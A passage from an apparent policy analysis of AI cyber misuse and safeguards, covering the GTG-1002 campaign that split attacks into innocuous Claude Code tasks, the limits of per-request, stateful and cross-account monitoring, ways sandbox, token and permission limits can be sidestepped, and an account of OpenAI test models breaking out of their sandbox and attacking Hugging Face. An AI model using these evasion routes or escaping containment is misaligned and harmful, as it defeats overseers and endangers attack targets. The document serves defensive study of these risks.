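When capability gain is zero, as in the first row, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. This makes sense because a bypass that yields only what people can already get elsewhere adds little danger. If the assessor gave even a small score for capability gain, the other axes would count too, and the high score for discoverability would raise the total. The result therefore depends heavily on the judgement of capability gain, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

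Sacks would presumably reject the result, because he was concerned about what else the bypass might unlock. The draft gives assessors little guidance on a technique that researchers have tried only on easy flaws. Assessors could use their discretion to raise the level, or test the technique on harder code before scoring it. Testing first is better, and a developer could do it within days.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, a developer has reason to block a kind of vulnerability discovery only until a comparable model is widely available, and the availability of Kimi K2.7 had already removed that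 reason for the flaws in the Amazon report.

It is less clear who should do the scoring. When Anthropic assessed the Amazon report, it was judging its own product. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to its findings, but they dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would make such disputes more precise, but it would not settle them unless someone other than the developer had a say in the score.

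By late 2026 the idea had moved from Anthropic and its partners to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. The rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had not named OpenAI or Meta as partners in June. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not a member.

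## The 2025 espionage campaign that hid an attack in ordinary-looking requests

The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with requests that any programmer might send. Nine months earlier, in September 2025, Anthropic had caught a group of hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, for real break-ins. The hackers had divided the work into many tasks that each looked harmless, so safeguards that checked one request at a time had little evidence of an attack.

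### The campaign called GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, labelled GTG-1002 by the company. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

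People chose the targets and built a framework that gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code. They also posed as employees of a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion campaign. At its busiest, the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.

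The 80 to 90% figure makes the operation sound more automatic than it was. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says that people built the framework, which was the hardest part. The percentage covers tactical work, so it presumably leaves out most of that effort. The hackers also had to check the results, because Claude's output exaggerated its findings and sometimes included passwords that did not work. Klein estimates that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, which is probably a better measure of what the hackers gained.

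Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and notifying targets.

The hackers used general models that Anthropic had released well before Mythos Preview. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and did hardly any advanced exploit development. Withholding the strongest exploit skill, as Anthropic did in April 2026, would therefore have done little to stop them.

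### What outside researchers doubted

Critics complained mostly that nobody outside Anthropic could check the report. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without these, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders can already detect. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This helps those firms but doesn't let the public verify the report.

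Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said it was unclear which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done equally well. This is a good question, because automated scanning is decades old. Running the same framework with conventional scripts in place of Claude would largely answer it.

The attribution also drew doubts. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, and activity that took place during office hours and stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said he had further evidence he could not share. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue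 of attack techniques, lists the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". The attribution is plausible, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for it. The lesson for safeguards does not depend on which government was involved.

Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Splitting the attack into small tasks at least partly explains the difference. A model may well refuse a security worker who openly describes a whole break-in test, but it does not refuse a small technical task with no context.

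### Intent belongs to the whole project

As with the requests in the Amazon report, the wording of a single step does not reveal its purpose. An administrator moving a company to new servers has to check which logins still work and copy the databases, and an intruder may do both for a different reason. Even a very good classifier can't distinguish the two people if it is given only one of these steps.

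*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some evidence of how ordinary the individual parts of GTG-1002 looked. The paper analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, lists the attack techniques each account used, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in how its framework linked the techniques into one operation.

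The score is weak evidence because Anthropic devised it and its own classifiers supplied part of it. The technique counts are more informative, and they suggest that a checklist of suspicious techniques would not have singled out the most dangerous group in the set. Treating the use of coding tools as suspicious would not have done so either, because 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code and presumably resembled its legitimate users in that respect.

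### Adding up weak evidence

Developers can defend against this by judging each account's history instead of single requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries (2025)* calls this a stateful defence. The developer records what each user has asked and received, and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence suggests misuse.

Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest users. Suppose also that an account sends twenty requests, each 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. These figures are assumptions. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the developer can multiply the starting odds by 1.5 for each request:

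$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.5^{20} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

There is now about one attacker for every three honest users with such a history, so a user with that history has about a 25% chance of being an attacker. The table shows how the odds build up.

| Requests seen together | Evidence multiplies the odds by | Attackers to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 6,700 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1 to 1,300 |
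| 10 | 58 | 1 to 170 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1 to 3 |

The twenty requests together would justify a second look, though no single one would. They would not justify an automatic ban, because three out of four such accounts are honest.

The calculation is too optimistic because real requests depend on one another. Someone who asks one question about network logins is probably working on a network and will ask more such questions whether or not they are honest, so the later requests add little information. If the twenty requests carry only as much information as five independent ones, the odds return to 1 to 1,300. Authorised penetration testers are the worst case, because their entire history can look like an attacker's.

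The method also fails when the developer can't see the requests together. If they come from four accounts that nobody has connected, each account's history contains five requests, and the odds for each account are again about 1 to 1,300. The developer also can't see them together if it deletes each request after answering it, or if some of the work goes to another company's model. GTG-1002 used more than one account, so the investigators had to connect accounts as well as requests.

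### How well monitoring works in tests

Combining a user's sessions helps detect attacks in experiments. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested three detectors on 336 scenarios, some of which were attacks spread over separate sessions. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks. The paper's own system, also called Magnet, found 75.0%. It keeps a running list of the harmful components each user has obtained and raises an alarm when the list covers enough of a known type of attack. A simpler method, which showed a model the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history, found 72.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's design.

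Magnet needs experts to list the components of each attack in advance, so it can miss new kinds of attack. It also assumes that an attacker uses only one account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks (2026)* tests monitoring for cyber misuse across accounts as well as sessions. When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations by 100 to 1, the monitor caught 85% of the campaigns and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor had to flag 9.0% of the harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. The paper still concludes that the method "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse.

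A monitor also has to catch an attack in time, because stolen data can't be recalled. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including harmful jobs split into innocent-looking requests. For each harmful transcript, they marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carried out the overall goal. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm fell inside that window.

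Given a random harmful split-up job and a random harmless one, the better monitors would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising the alarm in the right window. An early alarm interrupts someone who has not yet done anything wrong, and a late one only helps investigators. One model wrote the agents' side of these transcripts and simulated the tools' output, so alarms for real attacks could be easier or harder to time.

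Long programming sessions don't have to cause many false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse (2026)* describes a probe, like the one on Fable 5, that runs throughout a session. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to a million tokens, or about 18 sessions. It also flagged most of the recorded attacks that had got past an earlier set of safeguards, cutting the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. But it monitors one session at a time, so it doesn't deal with work spread over several.

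Results from daily use are more mixed. *ADR (2026)* reports on a system that monitors AI agents inside companies and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts correct and 49% false. The other 17% involved real attack techniques used without malicious intent, mostly by the companies' own security testers. Many of the false alerts came from complicated but harmless sessions, such as those analysing a large codebase. The correct alerts were often about exposed passwords and keys rather than intruders.

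### Keeping the requests

A developer can't review past requests that it has deleted. Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps nothing after processing a request. The 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overrode those agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage as an example of misuse that shows up only across many requests. The ten-day investigation into GTG-1002 would also have been difficult without records.

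Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their data.

Businesses objected strongly to the data retention rule. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, it overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, and they could not opt out. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use. Such companies could keep using Anthropic's older models without retention, but their programmers went without the strongest coding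 model, even if they did no security work.

The objection is about security as well as inconvenience. A company's conversations with a coding agent can contain its source code, customer records and passwords, and storing them for 30 days creates an attractive target for the kind of hacker the policy is meant to catch.

Anthropic's reply is right that the evidence has to be stored somewhere, but the developer does not have to hold it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since designed systems that leave it with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed in September.

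| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What happens when the system flags something |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable models | with Anthropic or a cloud provider, for at least 30 days | approved Anthropic reviewers can read the content |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | in the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | the customer's staff investigate |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | in storage the customer controls | OpenAI learns the type and severity of the risk, and the customer gets the full alert |

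These designs answer much of the privacy objection, but they have drawbacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now staff the alert queue. Sending alerts to the customer works well when someone has stolen its login or an employee is misusing their access, because the customer wants to know, but it works badly if the customer is a front for attackers, so Anthropic has to be careful about whom it accepts. OpenAI's version keeps more power with the developer, which can act on the signal but may have to do so without seeing what the user did. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

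Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the real-time classifiers still check that traffic. But zero retention means Anthropic lacks the longer history for these customers, which it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. These customers may be low-risk, but Anthropic warned in its September announcement that criminals were stealing business customers' credentials.

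OpenAI had treated visibility into how its cyber models are used as a condition of access since April. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that access to the more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, especially for customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose. For its other models, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default and grants zero retention to approved customers, but it reserves the right to withdraw that option for particular models and customers.

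*Path to Astra* (2026) also describes stricter treatment for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts and takes in more context when monitoring them. This puts most of the friction on a small group, which is better for ordinary programmers than a wider safety margin for everyone. But OpenAI does not explain in the announcement what makes an account higher-risk. If a history of security questions is enough, honest security researchers will often be in that group. OpenAI admits that its checks may also interrupt long agent tasks and work that seems unrelated to security.

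### Later campaigns and stolen accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It finds that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now provides much of the framework the 2025 hackers had to build themselves.

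A group called GTG-20006 ran a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and had Claude search network and security products for flaws around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. AI models often overstate what they find, but the group's own lab tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Attackers were thus already benefiting from the ability of models on general sale to find vulnerabilities.

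Stolen accounts weaken account-level monitoring as well as trusted access. The same report describes criminals who steal companies' keys to AI models and use them to run attacks, which are mixed in with the companies' normal work. One political hacker worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A sudden change in an account's activity could reveal the theft, but only to someone with enough of its history to know what is normal.

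All the malicious cyber activity Anthropic found involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging for the safeguards on Fable 5, though that model was on sale for only about nine weeks of the period, and a company can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic also argues that faster and broader operations are a greater danger than AI-written exploits. If that is right, much of what attackers gain from AI comes from its general ability to write code, use tools and carry out long tasks, which a developer can't withhold from a coding agent it wants programmers to buy.

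## Limits on code execution, network access and autonomy in Codex and Claude Code

A developer can still restrict these abilities inside the product. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both limit what a model can do with a programmer's files and command line. Such limits are useful for staged release only if they slow the search for vulnerabilities much more than they slow ordinary programming.

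### Default settings

On a programmer's own computer, Codex runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in the usual setting the agent can read files, edit them and run commands in the project's folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. In the cloud version, a setup phase can go online to install the software a project depends on. The agent then works offline by default.

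Claude Code relies more on judging each action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews the riskier actions before they run. Claude Code also has a sandbox for commands, but it is off by default.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands in the project | allowed without asking | mostly subject to the classifier |
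| Sandbox on the user's computer | on | off |
| Network | off | simple downloads allowed, riskier traffic blocked |
| Editing files outside the project | needs approval | subject to the classifier |
| Removing nearly all of these limits | one setting | one setting |

### Whom the limits protect

Most of these limits protect the user from the agent's mistakes and from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. OpenAI mentions misuse in one line of its introduction to the Codex controls, but the danger it describes when a user turns on network access is prompt injection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that isolating files is particularly important for stopping a hijacked Claude from changing sensitive system files.

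Auto mode has the same purpose. Its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and its default rules explicitly allow reading, reviewing and writing security-related code. A few rules would hinder an intruder, such as those against scanning neighbouring machines or opening a hidden outside connection. But a user can clear many blocks by naming the exact action and approving it, or can leave auto mode. This design makes sense for protecting users but does little to stop a user who is an attacker.

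The companies deal with deliberate misuse mainly in the model and on their own servers. OpenAI trained the first Codex model to refuse requests to develop malware, as the *Codex system card* describes. OpenAI says in its API documentation that Codex's sandboxing is separate from its cybersecurity safeguards.

Manual approval could have slowed a large search for vulnerabilities, because nobody can approve every command from a thousand agents. Anthropic moved away from manual approval for the benefit of ordinary users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

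Auto mode is therefore probably safer for honest users, and it lets them leave a model working for hours. Business customers who used it proposed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't, although this may be because keener users adopted it first. It also saves work for anyone who wants to run a long search for vulnerabilities.

### The same steps in a search and a repair

One person might ask an agent to look for unknown flaws in the server with the missing length check, and another might ask it to find out why the server crashes on long names.

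| Stage | Search for an unknown flaw | Repair of a reported crash | What would slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | follow outside input through one file after another | follow the name from the complaint to the copy | blocking access to files |
| Forming a suspicion | notice that nothing limits the name's length | notice the same thing | a small token budget |
| Running the program | send a long name and see whether the server crashes | send a long name, then check that the repair works | blocking execution, or asking before each command |
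| Repeating | move to the next file, perhaps hundreds of times | run the other tests and usually stop | caps on time, spending or the number of agents |

The default settings hardly affect the first three stages. Codex's network block would stop an agent from attacking a live website, but an agent can find a flaw in downloaded code without a network connection. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search offline, so an agent that can read, run and edit code in an offline folder has everything their method required.

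Stricter limits on running programs would hurt both users. *DebugHarness* (2026), a study of automated repair, tested a system with some of its parts removed and found that letting the model inspect a running program gave it a significant advantage in locating and repairing complex memory flaws. Even small network restrictions can interfere with debugging. Codex's optional network filter, when turned on, blocks connections to programs on the user's own machine unless the user adds an exception, so an agent might be unable to send the overlong name to the test server.

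A ban on execution would also hinder programmers more than attackers. An attacker could ask for an input that might trigger a bug, run it on another computer and paste the result back into the chat. A programmer could do the same, but pays for an agent to avoid that work.

Limiting repeated attempts is the most promising restriction, since repairing one crash takes far fewer attempts than searching a whole operating system. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They first had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then assigned agents to different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important. One of these runs found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine reachable over TCP.

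### How much tools and scaffolds matter

The strongest models seem to depend less on feedback from running code. Feedback improved average results on the input-prediction tasks in *SWE-Test*, but the gain varied widely between models. Without feedback, GLM-5.1 fell from 14 successes in 60 tasks to 1, while Qwen3.8-Max, the best model tested, fell only from 33 to 30. Each model had one attempt per task, so a difference of three could easily be chance. If the pattern holds for vulnerability discovery as a whole, blocking execution would severely limit weak models but have much less effect on the models developers worry about.

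Running code still helps to confirm a suspected flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran programs with a tool that detects memory errors, which let them separate real flaws from false alarms. Without this check, even a strong model would probably produce more false alarms for people to review.

Scaffolds can make a large difference too. *SWE-Test* ran five models on this part of vulnerability discovery, and all five did better with Claude Code, an ordinary programming product, than with Terminus 2, a generic scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of tasks with Claude Code, 16.7% with its own maker's coding tool and 3.7% with Terminus 2. It made several times as many tool calls with Terminus 2 as with its maker's tool, so more activity does not explain the gap between those two. Some of these combinations had fewer than 60 valid attempts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

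*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* provides the strongest evidence that scaffolds matter less for better models. In its main experiment, four models searched a real program for flaws that were not yet public. The researchers compared a minimal prompt with a carefully written one that included a map of how the program's functions call one another. They weighted each flaw by severity and averaged two runs.

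| Model | Change in severity-weighted findings |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open model | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-range open model | +36% |
| Composer-2.5, a cheap but strong model | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four | +2% |

The 2% gain is within the normal variation between runs, but the better scaffold still reduced GPT-5.5's false reports. The comparison changed the prompt and the map together, so it can't show which of them helped the weaker models.

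*VEX-Bench* (2026) also found that the choice of scaffold made only a modest difference to accuracy. Its 75 cases test whether a model can tell if a known flaw in a third-party component affects a particular project. It is easier to do this by reading than to find a new flaw that way. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. GPT-5.5 did better with Codex than with a rival scaffold, but used more than twice as many tokens per case.

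A developer could therefore slow a weak model considerably by deliberately shipping a poor scaffold. But to find vulnerabilities, a strong model seems to need only a good prompt and basic tools, which a developer can't remove from a coding product.

### Token budgets

A token budget limits how much a model can read, think and try. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the company network "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

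A cap below 30 million tokens might stop complete attacks, but it would also hinder ordinary software work and cut off the longest programming jobs. In the same report, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens also improved scores on two tests of ordinary software work by about 25%. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 programming tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions.

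The two kinds of work may still differ somewhat. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says that results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software engineering. A high cap might therefore hinder attackers a little more than programmers, but nobody has tested one model on both kinds of work under the caps a real product might use.

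Moderate caps would not reduce hacking by much in any case. AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The gain per doubling would be

$$\frac{30-5}{\log_2(50/2)} \approx 5.4$$

percentage points. Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million would reduce this model's success rate only to about 25%, and the attacker could spend the savings on a second attempt.

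Runs with large token budgets are also cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A spending cap high enough for a full-time programmer to use an agent every day would probably also allow many such runs.

### Customers who bring their own scaffold

The main objection to limits in Codex and Claude Code is that customers don't have to use either product. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and act on the replies. The customer then decides which commands run, on what machine and for how long, so the coding product's limits don't apply.

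Building a scaffold takes some skill, but good ones are available free. *MetaVul* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves a scaffold for detecting vulnerabilities, using pairs of flawed and repaired functions as practice. Scaffolds developed with one model also worked with others, and the code is public. A customer could also combine models from several companies. In the harness study, no combination of model and scaffold found more than 60.4% of the 265 confirmed flaws over two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were each found by only one model.

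Account limits apply whichever scaffold the customer uses, so they answer part of the objection. The thousand OpenBSD runs cost just under $20,000. One account with a spending cap of $1,000 a month would need up to 20 months to repeat them, which would discourage an amateur. Twenty accounts could do it in a month, because an agent searching one file doesn't need the results from another. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, but a stolen key may come with a very high limit.

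Limits on running time are easier to get around. An agent can write down what it has learned and continue in a new session, as programmers often need it to on large projects. *SWE-Test* ran five models for 12 hours on each of 11 programs, and together they found 13 confirmed bugs. Splitting those runs into shorter sessions would have inconvenienced the researchers but hardly stopped them.

Monitoring is the best reply, since every request must reach the developer's servers unless the model's weights are public. OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to its models if suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds. A monitor that covers the whole of a long task has a fair chance of recognising a break-in. It has less evidence when a thousand agents each review one file of an open-source project, which looks like a thorough audit and often is one. Anthropic openly permits such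 searches with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so there would be no reason to block them unless the user moved on to exploits.

### OpenAI's limits on its own research

Developers also run coding agents themselves, often before they have finished the safeguards for customers. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened after several models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. A sandbox is software and can have flaws, so it becomes less dependable as the model inside gets better at finding them.

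OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the incident, the company immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, evidently because it couldn't do without execution for long. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

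The new rules require stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. OpenAI also separated riskier work from the internet so that breaking one program or supporting service should not be enough to get out. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and left fewer permissions switched on. The strictest controls apply to its cyber models and to Astra, the model it was then preparing.

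OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

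These controls make a model less likely to harm outsiders during research, but do not reduce its hacking skill. OpenAI says they brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", separate from a two-week pause in some training. Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. On 18 August, about a month after the incident, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments.

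## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, general releases delayed over cyber risk

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice delayed the public release of a general-purpose model because of its hacking skill. Customers got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days after a small group of partners did. They got GPT-6 Astra 27 days after OpenAI warned that it might have reached a new level of danger. A delay withholds both hacking and programming skill from everyone outside the chosen group until it ends, so it doesn't separate the two. Its value depends on how the developer and the defenders use the time.

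### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed US officials what Sol could do before launching it on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the officials asked for a limited preview first. OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners that day and told the government who they were. It made Sol generally available on 9 July.

A US executive order of 2 June was meant to lead to a framework for AI and cybersecurity, but when Sol was ready, OpenAI and the administration were still developing it and had no repeatable process for releasing models. The preview was therefore based on a request, and OpenAI could promise other customers only that they would get Sol "in the coming weeks". OpenAI probably didn't feel very free to refuse the request, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline two weeks earlier.

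OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it as a long-term arrangement because it keeps the best tools from developers and cyber defenders as well as attackers. The objection seems fair, since a short list of partners leaves out most people with software to defend, as Project Glasswing's did in April.

OpenAI also held back two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, during the preview. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. Unless Terra was much better at hacking than at other work, withholding it denied attackers very little, while customers kept paying twice as much for similar results.

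Officials had better reasons to be careful with Sol itself. On ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at building exploits. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits, but it did not build a complete working exploit chain by itself.

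OpenAI used the preview to test whether honest customers could do their normal work with the safeguards on. It expected some wrongful refusals, and some delays while a larger model reviewed a paused answer. Thirteen days is probably long enough to notice the most common false alarms, but far too short for maintainers to find and fix many vulnerabilities and distribute the patches. The heaviest attack testing, more than 700,000 chip-hours of automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks, came before the preview, so it did not result from the delay in general release.

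### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to decide how to treat a new model. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

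The Critical threshold is much higher. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, and meeting either is enough:

- The model can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

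A hardened system, such as a modern browser with its sandbox, has strong defences added by its maintainers. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development and internal use, because it could do damage before any customer uses it.

OpenAI says it first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February, the month it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so some reports are wrong to call GPT-5.6 Sol the first. By September, the High rating was of little use for telling models apart. OpenAI had retired the two tests it used for that rating because they had become too easy, and it also treated the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High.

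### From warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on tests only a few days old, it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risk. In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the market but used it freely inside the company.

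On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was the first time it had paused development in response to safety concerns (Fortune, 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. The delay had begun earlier, because OpenAI had been preparing for that rating since the warning. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Access through Daybreak Blue, the trusted-access tier for defenders, was to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the early group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

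### Evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company gave the model five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and counted the best outcome. The score therefore means that Astra exploited every flaw at least once to run code of its choice, and it did so even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspects that the perfect score overstates Astra's ability, since many of these flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit for the 2023 flaw it was given. It then recalled a 2024 flaw that was also present in the old version of the engine, and exploited that instead. This approach would not work against an up-to-date browser.

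OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine. The flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. Astra achieved full exploits much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. The test was small and covered only one program.

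Another test, SRE-Bench, measures how well models reverse engineer binaries, which Anthropic's classifiers treat as more suspicious than source code. It uses 262 binaries made from 19 privately written programs. With four attempts at each binary, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. A developer that allows searches of source code but blocks searches of binaries is therefore withholding a skill that Astra has almost in full, at least at this test's level of difficulty.

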